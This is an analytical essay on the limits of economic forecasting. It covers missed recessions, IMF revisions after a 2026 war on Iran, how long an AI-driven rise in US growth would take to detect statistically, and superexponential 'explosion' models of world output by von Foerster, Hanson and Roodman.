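Forecasters usually can't tell which year a country's economy will shrink, even if they know that it does so every eight or ten years. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. By April of the preceding year, the consensus of private economists had predicted a fall in output for only five of the 153 recessions (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). Private and official forecasts were almost identical, so consulting both would not have helped.

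That failure is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. The 153 recessions are spread over about 1,450 country-years, so output fell in roughly one year in ten. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.5% next year, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The chance of a recession is then 18%, but the best single forecast is still 2.5%. To forecast a fall in output, the forecaster would need evidence strong enough to move the central estimate below zero, and such evidence is rarely available a year ahead. A fairer test is whether forecasters report the probability of a recession.

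Forecasters' errors are harder to excuse once a recession has begun. An and colleagues found that forecasters generally sensed that a recession year would be different and revised their forecasts faster than usual, but still missed the size of the recession by a wide margin until the year was almost over. The economist Andrew Brigden checked the IMF's forecasts since 1988. BNN Bloomberg reported that even in the spring of the year in which a downturn occurred, the IMF was projecting only 111 slumps, fewer than a quarter of those that happened. Brigden found no recession in a developed economy that the IMF had forecast more than a few months ahead.

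The pandemic recession is the clearest example of one that forecasters could not have predicted from the usual economic data. In January 2020, the IMF expected advanced economies to grow 1.6% that year, but they shrank 3.9%. World output fell 3.0% at market exchange rates.

The war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has been another test of forecasters. The table shows the IMF's successive forecasts of 2026 GDP growth. The first two columns come from Zawya's *IMF slashes growth forecast for Middle East* (2026) for Iran and Saudi Arabia, and from EnterpriseAM for Qatar, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies as a group. The October figures come from Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026), except the Gulf monarchies' figure, which comes from Nagraj's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026).

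| Economy | Before the war | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 3.6% | −6.8% | −16.0% |
| Qatar | 6.1% | −8.6% | −15.6% |
| Iran (April forecast for the fiscal year from March) | 1.1% | −6.1% | −7.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.5% | 3.1% | −3.3% |
| Gulf monarchies together | 4.3% | 2.0% | −4.8% |

Kuwait has the lowest growth forecast, at −16.7%. If the October forecasts are right, Kuwait, Iraq and Qatar will all pass Barro and Ursúa's 10% threshold within a single year.

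Forecasters cannot be blamed for leaving a war out of their central forecast, but they were also slow to revise their forecasts after it began. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) assumed a short war. At that point the IMF knew that oil exports had stopped, but not when they would resume. In July, more than four months after the fighting began, it still expected Saudi Arabia to grow 1.7%, and by October it had lowered that forecast by 5 percentage points. An and colleagues describe the same pattern of large revisions that come too late.

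The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) forecast world growth of 3.1% in 2026, and the forecast was the same a year later. This was partly luck, because stronger-than-expected investment in AI offset the energy shock. The IMF's deputy research director said that growth would have dropped to 2.5% if countries had not drawn down oil reserves and found other suppliers. According to *The IMF cuts its 2026 growth forecasts across the Gulf* (Clowes, 2026), the Middle East and North Africa is the only region that the IMF expects to shrink in 2026.

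The IMF now expects output in the Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan to fall 1.3% in 2026 and then grow 6.6% (Gulf Times, *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026*). As in Libya, the rebound depends on peace, and most of it will not happen if the fighting continues.

An economy can grow during a war. Ukraine's grew 1.8% in 2025, and the IMF forecasts growth of 1% in 2026 and 3.5% in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IMF sticks to 3.5% Ukraine growth in 2027 after 1% in 2026* (2026). For 2027, the World Bank expects growth of only 1.5%, and the Ukrainian investment company Dragon Capital expects output to fall by 1%. Such a wide range for a year that is about to start shows how much these forecasts depend on assumptions about the war.

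### Forecasts of unbroken growth

A forecast of steady growth for decades can mean that output will grow on average or that it will rise every year. The second is nearly always unlikely to hold. If a rich country shrinks in one year out of eight and the years are independent, it has a 26% chance of growing for ten years in a row and a 2% chance of growing for thirty. One of the poorest countries, which grows in 62% of years, has less than a 1% chance of growing for ten. Long runs of growth are somewhat likelier than this because bad years tend to cluster, and a few countries, such as China, do much better.

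Forecasting average growth is much safer, provided the average includes the bad years. Pritchett and Summers's forecasts include them because they use the complete records of 142 countries, but forecasts that extend a boom's growth rate leave them out. The resulting error can be roughly estimated from the disaster record. If disasters have a 3.5% chance of occurring each year and reduce output by an average of 21%, with half of the fall permanent, they lower expected growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year. The reduction is about 0.2 points at the post-war disaster rate for countries outside the rich group, where the average fall is 17%. Over thirty years, these reductions lower expected output by 5% to 10%. The loss is very uneven, because many countries would have no disaster in that time and others would have two.

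Over-optimism about growth can also make a contraction more likely. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions were more common in countries for which the IMF had earlier been too optimistic. Because optimism might be higher in countries already heading for trouble, they used the fact that some IMF mission chiefs, who lead the fund's work on a country, are consistently more optimistic than others. Countries that happened to get an optimistic chief later had more recessions, apparently because governments and households had borrowed in expectation of growth that did not happen. Cerra and Saxena also found that forecasts were too optimistic before financial crises.

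The largest risk to gross world product is a shock that hits most countries at once, because growth elsewhere partly offsets regional slumps. An economy growing 2% a year needs more than five years to make up a permanent 10% loss, while one growing 30% a year needs about five months. A contraction before explosive growth began could still delay it by years by cutting the investment expected to produce it.

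## The United States: steady growth and the time needed to notice a change

Deep contractions have been rare in rich countries since the Second World War, and over longer periods their average growth has been very steady. In the United States, output per person has grown by 1.7% a year since 1820 (Roodman, 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). At that rate it doubles every 41 years and grows about 29-fold in two centuries. An effect of AI on growth should therefore be easier to notice in the United States than in a country where growth is erratic. How soon it would become noticeable depends on the size of the effect and on how much growth varies from year to year.

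### Why extrapolation works for rich countries

In the Danish example that Pritchett and Summers used, output per person was $3,891 in 1910 (in 1990 international dollars) and grew 1.9% a year between 1890 and 1916. Compounding that rate gives $23,212 for 2010, only 1.3% below the actual figure of $23,513. However, the calculation covers only the 94 years from 1916, although they date the starting level to 1910. Over the full century from 1910, the forecast would have been about $26,000, which is 11% too high. That is still an error of only 0.1 percentage points a year in the growth rate, over a period with two world wars and the Great Depression.

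For Pritchett and Summers, Denmark was an easy case because it was already growing at close to the world average. With a persistence of 0.3 and an average of 2%, regression to the mean would have given a forecast of 1.97% for Denmark, almost the same as its 1.9% growth rate, and 4.1% for a country growing 9% a year.

Calling leading countries steady is also somewhat circular, since a country is among today's leaders only if it kept growing. In 1890, Argentina was about as rich as Austria, France or Germany and much richer than Italy, Norway, Sweden or Spain. A forecaster at the time would have had good reason to expect reliable growth from Argentina, and would have been badly wrong.

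It is also unclear why growth in the leading countries has been so steady. Roodman notes that standard growth models produce a constant rate only if the modeller assumes one. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that growth ultimately comes from population growth, because more people produce more ideas. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, without a similar fall in the growth of output per person. Roodman therefore doesn't rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a temporary departure from a much longer history of acceleration. Without an agreed explanation for why growth has been steady, it is hard to say what would change that.

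### Volatility since 1930

Average US GDP growth has been much steadier than growth in individual years. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates US GDP, has yearly growth rates from 1930 onwards. The table gives approximate averages and volatility for total GDP. The last row uses growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, as published by the Federal Reserve (2025).

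| Period | Average growth | Volatility (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–39 | 1.3% | 8.5 |
| 1950–84 | 3.8% | 2.7 |
| 1985–2007 | 3.2% | 1.2 |
| 2010–19 | 2.4% | 0.4 |
| 2020–24 | 2.3% | 2.2 |

The table leaves out the financial crisis years of 2008, when GDP grew 0.1%, and 2009, when it fell 2.6%. Adding those two years to the period from 1985 raises its volatility from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

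Economists call the calm after 1984 the Great Moderation, and they disagree about its cause. Some credit the Federal Reserve, which brought inflation down in the early 1980s and kept it low, so it no longer had to cause deep recessions to control prices. Others point to changes in the economy. Services, whose output varies less than that of factories, became a larger share of GDP, and computers helped firms keep smaller inventories, so they did not have to cut production as sharply when sales slowed. Still others credit luck, because the oil shocks and other disturbances of those years were smaller than those of the 1970s.

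The 2008 crisis suggests that luck played at least some part in the calm before it. Services and better stock control did not prevent that recession or the one in 2020. But the 2010s were even calmer than the years before the crisis, so the calm can't have been only a lucky run that ended in 2007.

The pandemic made GDP growth more volatile but had little effect on its average. GDP fell 1.0% in 2020 and rose 5.7% in 2021, an average of 2.3% a year. The growth in 2021 was a rebound from the 2020 decline, but taken alone it could have been mistaken for the start of a boom.

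### Forecasts for the rest of the century

Long-run forecasts are imprecise even when past growth has been steady. Müller and Watson's 67% range for US growth per person over 75 years was 1.5% to 2.4% a year, and the range for the whole world is wider. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared estimates from expert forecasts and a statistical model of long-run trends. Their median for world growth per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, which is substantially more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed.

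| World growth per person, 2010–2100 | Output per person in 2100 (2010 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1.0% (one standard deviation below the median) | 2.4 |
| 2.1% (median) | 6.5 |
| 3.2% (one standard deviation above the median) | 17 |

If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the true figure has about a one in three chance of falling outside even this range.

A distribution of ninety-year average growth rates can also include short periods of very fast growth. A single year of 30% growth would raise the average from 2.1% to only about 2.4%, well within the range. A decade of 30% growth would raise it to about 4.9%, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the median and has a probability below 1% on a bell curve. But such estimates are based on past data or on what experts expected at the time, so this probability would be of little use if AI changed how the economy grows.

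Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) again found very wide uncertainty over a hundred years in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, the final version of their 113-country study. Their model splits each country's output per person into a global path shared by all countries and the country's position relative to it. Countries move towards the shared path extremely slowly. In the working paper version, they estimated that half of a gap takes between 78 and 502 years to close for 90% of countries.

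The shared path matters most for predicting gross world product (GWP), because a surprise in it affects every country at once, while surprises in individual countries can offset each other. The model therefore allows the path's average growth rate to drift over time. So far that rate has drifted little. Output per person in the OECD countries rose from $4,600 in 1900 to $41,500 in 2017, or 1.9% a year, although Müller and colleagues note that US growth has slowed over the last two decades of their data.

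### How many years a change takes to show

Suppose that growth varies around its average with a volatility of s percentage points, and that the average then rises by d points. By the square-root rule, the average of n new yearly figures has a standard deviation of s/√n. By convention, a rise stands out from noise if it is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations, a gap that chance alone would produce in one direction or the other about one time in twenty. Setting d equal to 1.96 × s/√n and solving for n gives

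n = (1.96 × s / d)²

With a volatility of 2 points, a half-point rise in growth takes about 61 years to notice, a 3-point rise takes about two years, and a 13-point rise is noticeable within one year. The next table repeats the calculation using the volatility of growth in the calm years of 1985–2007 (1.2 points), of growth per person in the United States from 1947 to 2014 (2.4 points), and of growth in a typical developing country (5.9 points).

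| Rise in average growth | s = 1.2 | s = 2 | s = 2.4 | s = 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 22 years | 61 years | 89 years | 535 years |
| 1 point | 5.5 years | 15 years | 22 years | 134 years |
| 2 points | 1.4 years | 3.8 years | 5.5 years | 33 years |
| 3 points | under 1 year | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 15 years |
| 13 points | under 1 year | under 1 year | under 1 year | under 1 year |

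The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of d, so a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect. In March 2026, Federal Reserve policymakers raised their median estimate of long-run US growth from 1.8% to 2.0%, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*. At a volatility of 2 points, a change of that size would take 384 years to confirm, but after 75 years it would make the economy 16% larger than it would otherwise be.

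These times are too short, for several reasons:

- **Bad luck.** After n years, the observed rise is as likely to fall short of the threshold as to pass it. For a four in five chance of passing, the waiting time roughly doubles, to about 125 years for a rise of half a point and 3.5 years for a rise of 3 points.
- **An uncertain baseline.** The formula assumes that the old average is known exactly. If it has to be estimated from 80 years of data, the time needed to detect a rise of half a point goes from 61 years to about 265. At a volatility of 2.4 points, no number of future years would be enough, because the old average is itself too uncertain. For a rise of 3 points, the baseline hardly matters.
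- **Related years.** Yearly swings may not be independent. A correlation of 0.3 between successive years would nearly double the wait for a small rise. In the US data the effect is probably smaller. Müller and Watson's long-run standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 2.4 for single years, lengthens the wait by about 17%.
- **Repeated checks.** Someone who tests each new yearly figure for twenty years has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm of faster growth.
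- **Revisions.** The Federal Reserve (2024) listed US growth in 2022 as 0.7%, and a year later the figure was 1.3%. That revision alone is larger than a rise of half a point.

AI might also raise growth gradually. Suppose expected growth rises by half a point every year, from 2% to 2.5%, then 3% and so on. With a volatility of 2 points, the average of the new figures would not pass the threshold until the sixth year, when expected growth would already be 5%. Yearly noise can therefore hide a gradual acceleration at first, but not for long if the acceleration continues.

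### Musk's forecast for 2027

On 18 September 2026, Elon Musk guessed that AI would raise US growth from about 2% to about 4% in 2027, and perhaps higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Reuters' *Fed forecasts see latest hike followed by another before end of year* (2026) reports that two days earlier, Federal Reserve officials had published a median forecast of 2.4% for 2027. Their individual forecasts ranged from 2% to 2.9%, and Musk gave no basis for his own, as The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) points out.

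Growth of 4% would be high for the United States today but not by historical standards. GDP grew at least that fast in more than half of the years from 1950 to 1984, but in only one year after 2000, during the rebound of 2021. The Federal Reserve's own record of forecast errors also leaves room for it. In March 2025, the 70% range for growth in the following year extended 2 points on either side of the median. A range of the same width around the forecast for 2027 would run from 0.4% to 4.4%. If errors follow a bell curve, growth of 4% or more then has roughly a one in five chance even if the median forecast is sound and AI does nothing unexpected. (The true chance is probably a little lower, because a forecast made in September has less time to go wrong than one made in March.)

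One year of 4% growth would therefore be only weak evidence that Musk was right about AI. With errors of this size, such a year would be only 1.4 times as likely if AI had raised expected growth to 4% as it would be if expected growth were still 2.4%. It would take about six years to tell those two averages apart if volatility were 2 points, or a little over two years if growth were as stable as it was from 1985 to 2007.

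A rise in growth can also be real but temporary, as was probably the case during the computer and internet boom of the late 1990s. GDP grew by more than 4% in each year from 1997 to 2000, about 1.3 points faster than its average since 1985. With a volatility of 1.2 points, four such years pass the simple test, but they narrowly fail when the test includes the uncertainty of the baseline. Growth then dropped to 1.0% in 2001 and averaged 2.5% until 2007, so a forecaster who had detected the rise in 2000 would have been wrong to expect it to last.

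### The growth figures for 2026

The latest quarterly figure is only weak support for Musk. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. If quarters are independent, the annual rate for a single quarter has a standard deviation about twice that of growth over a full year. With a yearly volatility of 2 points, a quarter at 4.3% is therefore only about 0.6 standard deviations above a 2% average.

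Recent quarters have swung by about that much. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives growth of 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025 and 4% for the second. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.4% for the third quarter and 0.7% for the fourth, though Brown's newer figure for the fourth is 0.2%. Revisions also change the estimates. In August, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave growth of 2.1% for the first quarter of 2026 and 1.5% for the second, and the agency has since revised the second-quarter figure to 2.2%.

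The average of the last four quarters (0.2%, 2.1%, 2.2% and 4.3%) is 2.2%, which is about how fast the economy has grown for most of the past fifteen years. In September, Federal Reserve officials forecast growth of 2.3% for 2026. Growth in the last quarter would have to fall to about 0.6% to match that, so the forecast may be too low, but probably not by much.

AI is affecting these figures, mainly through spending on data centres and their equipment. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, with information-processing equipment up 37.4%, software up 9.6% and research and development up 7.5%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Consumer spending also grew by 3.8%, so growth did not come only from AI.

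GDP includes this investment when companies make it, whether or not the AI later proves useful. Suppose AI investment in a $30 trillion economy rises by $300 billion in one year, and half of the increase is spent on imported chips. Statisticians subtract imports because other countries produced them, so the increase adds $150 billion, or 0.5 percentage points, to growth. If investment then stays at its new level, it adds nothing to growth the following year, and if it falls, it lowers growth. If AI instead raises productivity, or output per hour worked, by an extra 0.5% every year, growth is half a point higher for as long as that continues, even if investment stays flat.

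Adding up AI spending overstates its contribution to growth, because an investment boom would also be expected to raise imports and displace other investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports both effects in the third quarter. Imports of chips and other AI-related goods surged, and home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% as data centres crowded it out. High mortgage rates also hurt housing, so data centres were probably not the only cause.

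Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, expects growth in 2027 to stay above the consensus forecast but to rely increasingly on a boom in capital spending driven by AI and defence, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026). Growth could therefore reach Musk's number through construction and equipment purchases before AI has made most workers much more productive. Output per hour in industries that use AI but do not build it, and growth in the years after AI investment levels off, would be better guides to AI's lasting effects.

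## World output over 12,000 years: predictions of an explosion

American growth has been steady for two centuries, but over thousands of years the growth of the world economy has sped up greatly. The table gives the average yearly growth of gross world product (GWP) in the estimates Roodman compiled.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
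| 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973 to 2019 | 3.4% | 21 years |

The figures before 1500 are rough guesses, but growth has clearly been far faster since the industrial revolution than before it. Several researchers have fitted this pattern with equations in which growth speeds up as the economy or the population gets larger. When extended into the future, these equations reach infinity on a specific date. The most famous of these dates, 13 November 2026, has just passed.

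### Growth that rises with size

Suppose that a quantity y, such as population or output, changes over time according to

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Its growth rate is then s × y^B, so B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant, as in ordinary compound growth. If B is above 0, growth is superexponential, meaning the growth rate rises with y. If B is 1, for example, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles.

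Take an economy of size 1 that is growing 2% a year, with B equal to 1. It doubles after 25 years, and its growth rate is then 4%. The next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that 6.25 years, and so on. The doubling times add up to 50 years, so the economy goes through infinitely many doublings before year 50. In general, if g is the present growth rate, then

years until infinity = 1 / (B × g)

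With growth starting at 3% a year, output would become infinite in about 33 years if B is 1, 60 years if B is 0.55 and 330 years if B is 0.1. The predicted date is very sensitive to both B and the initial growth rate.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) gives an economic reason why B might be above 0. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much with the old technology, and technology that is twice as good doubles this again, so output rises to 4. With four times the output, the economy invests four times as much in the next generation. This raises every input from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. The acceleration comes from technology, because everyone can use an idea at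 once. Models with steady growth, such as Robert Solow's from the 1950s, rule this out by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They argued that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might overcome hazards more easily and grow faster. They fitted the superexponential equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

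population = 179 billion / (years until doomsday)^0.99

with doomsday in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The exponent corresponds to a B of almost exactly 1. The formula typically missed their data by about 7%, which is very good for two thousand years of history.

The table compares the formula with actual population. The figures for 1960 and 2000 are from Roodman's data, and the one for 2020 is a United Nations estimate.

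| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 15.5% | 1.0% |

For the first day of 2026, the formula gives 205 billion people, about 25 times the actual population. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, the formula gives 15 billion people for 2020.

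World population stayed ahead of the formula for almost twenty years after its growth rate fell below the formula's. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and was below the formula's rate from the mid-1970s, but population was far enough ahead by then that slower growth took until the 1990s to use up the lead. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", was therefore correct at the time. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, and in Roodman's data it fell behind at about that time. Anyone who checked only the number of people would have missed the change of regime that was already visible in the growth rate.

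A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, attributes the failure to the model's neglect of finite resources. That is a reasonable objection to any forecast of infinity, but it doesn't explain why population growth slowed while most people were becoming richer. Women had 4.97 children on average in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. One explanation, which Roodman adopts, is that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Von Foerster and his colleagues had predicted their date on the condition that population kept growing as it had, and they recommended birth control to prevent that outcome.

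According to the same blog post, a doomsday around 2100, with a slightly larger exponent, also fits the historical data fairly well. So even in 1960 the close fit did not determine the date as precisely as the margin of 5.5 years suggested.

### Hanson's growth modes

Another way to describe the same history is as a few long periods, each with its own constant growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised 2000), does this for world output over two million years. Its formula combines three growth modes and lets one replace another either suddenly or gradually.

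| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | before the data begin |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

This model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best curve with a single accelerating trend. That curve reached infinity in 2004.

Hanson then estimated how fast a fourth mode would grow if it sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones had. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Output that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year, so such a mode could not last long. In the December 2000 version, Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days within the next century.

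His method predicts much less precisely when the next mode would start. If the industrial mode multiplies output as much as an earlier mode did before another replaced it, the next one should have started in 1976 or 1996, or will start in 2072, depending on which earlier mode one uses. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The estimated doubling time of the industrial mode barely changed, at 6.4 years, but the date at which it became dominant moved from 2020 to 2060. The refitted model predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold.

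Growth has since been slower than the model predicted. When two modes are equally important in Hanson's formula, growth is the average of their rates, which would have been about 5.7% in 2020. World output grew 3.6% a year in the 2010s. Some of this gap comes from Hanson's data, which include a large upward adjustment for new and better products.

His projection of the next mode is based on two changes of mode in world output and a comparison with the evolution of animal brains. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts it as a best guess but finds no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

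### Roodman's model

Neither of these approaches allows for the lasting effects of chance. A plague or the fall of an empire appears only as a gap between the curve and the data, even though it would have made the economy smaller and slowed its later growth. Roodman added a random term to the superexponential equation, using mathematics developed for pricing financial options:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × Y^(1+B/2) dW

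Here Y is GWP, and the first bracket contains growth that rises with the size of the economy and decay at a constant rate, δ. The last term contains the random shock in each instant, dW, and σ sets the size of the shocks. A shock changes Y itself, so all later growth starts from the new level. For example, if an invention happened to arrive a thousand years early, the economy would take off sooner.

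Roodman's main data set has 36 figures for world output between 10,000 BC and 2019. It starts at $1.6 billion (in 1990 dollars), which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year. From 1950 it has one figure per decade, plus one for 2019. Because the oldest figures are so uncertain, he gave them a third of the weight of the newest.

His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, growth becomes about 46% faster each time the economy doubles. He simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BC, and actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. The simulated take-off dates varied greatly. One of the 20 histories he plotted reached infinity by 3000 BC, while others had not by AD 5000.

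The median date at which output becomes infinite, starting from its 2019 level, is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Even if the estimates were exactly right, random shocks would make the date uncertain, with an 80% chance that it falls between about 2040 and 2056. On the median path, growth passes 30% a year in about 2040. The calculated probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but this assumes that the equation is true, and the chance that it is false is much larger.

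The date depends on which data go into the estimate:

| Data | B | Median year of infinity | Outcomes spread evenly over the predicted range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | no |
| From 1 million BC, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | yes |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | no |
| From 10,000 BC, one per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | yes |

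The last column reports a test of fit. If the equation is right, a tenth of the actual outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the range predicted for them, a tenth in the next, and so on. The two versions with yearly data fail this test. The other two pass, though Roodman warns that they may do so only because they have few observations. All four versions fail a second test, which checks whether a high outcome tends to follow another high one. This should not happen if the shocks are independent.

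Adding 19 years of data after 2000 also moved the median predicted year of the explosion from 2031 to 2047. The same equation gives 2175 when applied to population and 2028 when applied to output per person. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had estimated 2052, give or take ten years, from population and economic data.

### What yearly swings do to the estimate

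Roodman drops most of the yearly figures after 1950, mainly because of how economies recover from bad years. World output fell 0.7% in 2009 and grew 5.8% in 2010. In his equation, growth depends only on the current size of the economy, not on its size before the slump. A fall followed by fast growth therefore looks like evidence that smaller economies grow faster, which lowers the estimate of B. He keeps one figure per decade so that most slumps and rebounds cancel out.

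This argument is plausible, but the choice moves the date by 26 years and leaves out most of the evidence that growth since 1950 has been steady and has not accelerated. For an economy of the size reached in 2019, the equation gives growth of about 4.3% with yearly data. The preferred version gives nearly 7%, almost twice the actual rate in the 2010s. If B were 0.55 but growth started from its actual 3.6%, the equation would predict infinite output in the early 2070s.

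The preferred version also has far too much noise for the modern economy. Its random term implies that the volatility of yearly world growth was about 5 percentage points in 1950 and 10 in 2019. In Roodman's data, the volatility from 1951 to 2019 was 1.4 points. With a volatility of 10 points, output would shrink in about one year out of four, but it shrank in only one of those 69 years.

The mismatch arises because a single σ has to cover 12,000 years and because shocks in the equation get larger as the economy grows. Roodman chose this form because it can be solved exactly, and he acknowledges that it may misstate how random history was. Canning and colleagues found the opposite pattern across countries, with larger economies being steadier.

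So much noise makes the equation hard to refute. With a volatility of 10 points, several years of slow growth could easily be bad luck, but with the volatility actually observed, they would be strong evidence that the economy no longer follows the equation.

### The industrial revolution as a surprise

To find out whether past forecasters could have used his method, Roodman fitted the equation only to the data before each date and compared its forecast with the next figure. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the range forecast from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind each of those forecasts included the previous surprise. If the equation were right and the shocks independent, the chance of three such outcomes in a row would be about one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth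 broke with the past.

The industrial revolution was therefore a change of regime in the world economy, not just a run of good luck within the old one. World output grew by about 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 0.8% from 1820 to 1870 and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913. Each rate lasted for decades, long enough for people to notice the change, but they could not have predicted from earlier trends how far growth would rise. Even an equation that assumed accelerating growth produced forecasts that were too low three times in a row.

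Growth exceeded the equation's median in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, by less each decade, and has fallen short of it since 1980. The table applies the preferred equation to Roodman's own figures. It gives the equation's median growth for each period, starting from actual output at the beginning of that period. The last column gives the probability, under the equation, of slower growth than actually occurred.

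| Period | Growth per year, equation | Growth per year, actual | Probability of slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 96% |
| 1960–70 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 92% |
| 1970–80 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 67% |
| 1980–90 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 43% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 34% |
| 2000–10 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 34% |
| 2010–19 | 6.6% | 3.6% | 22% |
| 2019–26 | 7.8% | about 3% | 16% |

The median path puts GWP at about $124 trillion in 1990 dollars by 2026, 69% above its 2019 level. Growth of about 3% a year, including the pandemic and the IMF's forecast for this year, gives about $91 trillion, a rise of 23%. The equation implies about a one-in-six chance of growth this slow, so the shortfall alone is unremarkable. With volatility of 1.4 points, as in 1951 to 2019, a gap this large over seven years would be about nine standard deviations.

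The steady decline in the last column is stronger evidence against the equation than any single row. The equation implies that growth should have risen nearly fivefold since the 1950s, but it fell by about a third. If the equation is right, growth was high by chance during the post-war boom and has been low by chance since about 1980. Starting from output in 2026 instead of 2019 moves the median explosion date from 2047 to about 2051, and re-estimating B with the new data would probably move it further.

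AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows a similar problem with other data. A superexponential trend fitted only to the figures from AD 1 to 500 reaches infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000. A trend fitted to the figures from 500 to 1000 reaches it around 2100, and one fitted to the figures from 1300 to 1950 reaches it in the late twentieth century. Growth fell far behind these trends during the twentieth century.

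### Guesses about the distant past

Critics also doubt the data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, argues that estimates of ancient population and output are too unreliable to show whether growth was accelerating before modern times. Even in the 1970s, experts' estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%, so estimates for the year 500 deserve little confidence.

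The way Roodman built his series supports this objection. For 19 of the 36 figures, income per person is either an assumed subsistence level or an interpolation based on population, so the series is much smoother than real history. World output is exactly $88.0 billion in the years 200, 400 and 500. In the series, income per person falls between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death because fewer workers shared the land. The main source on ancient population contains a joking admission that some of its numbers were guesses.

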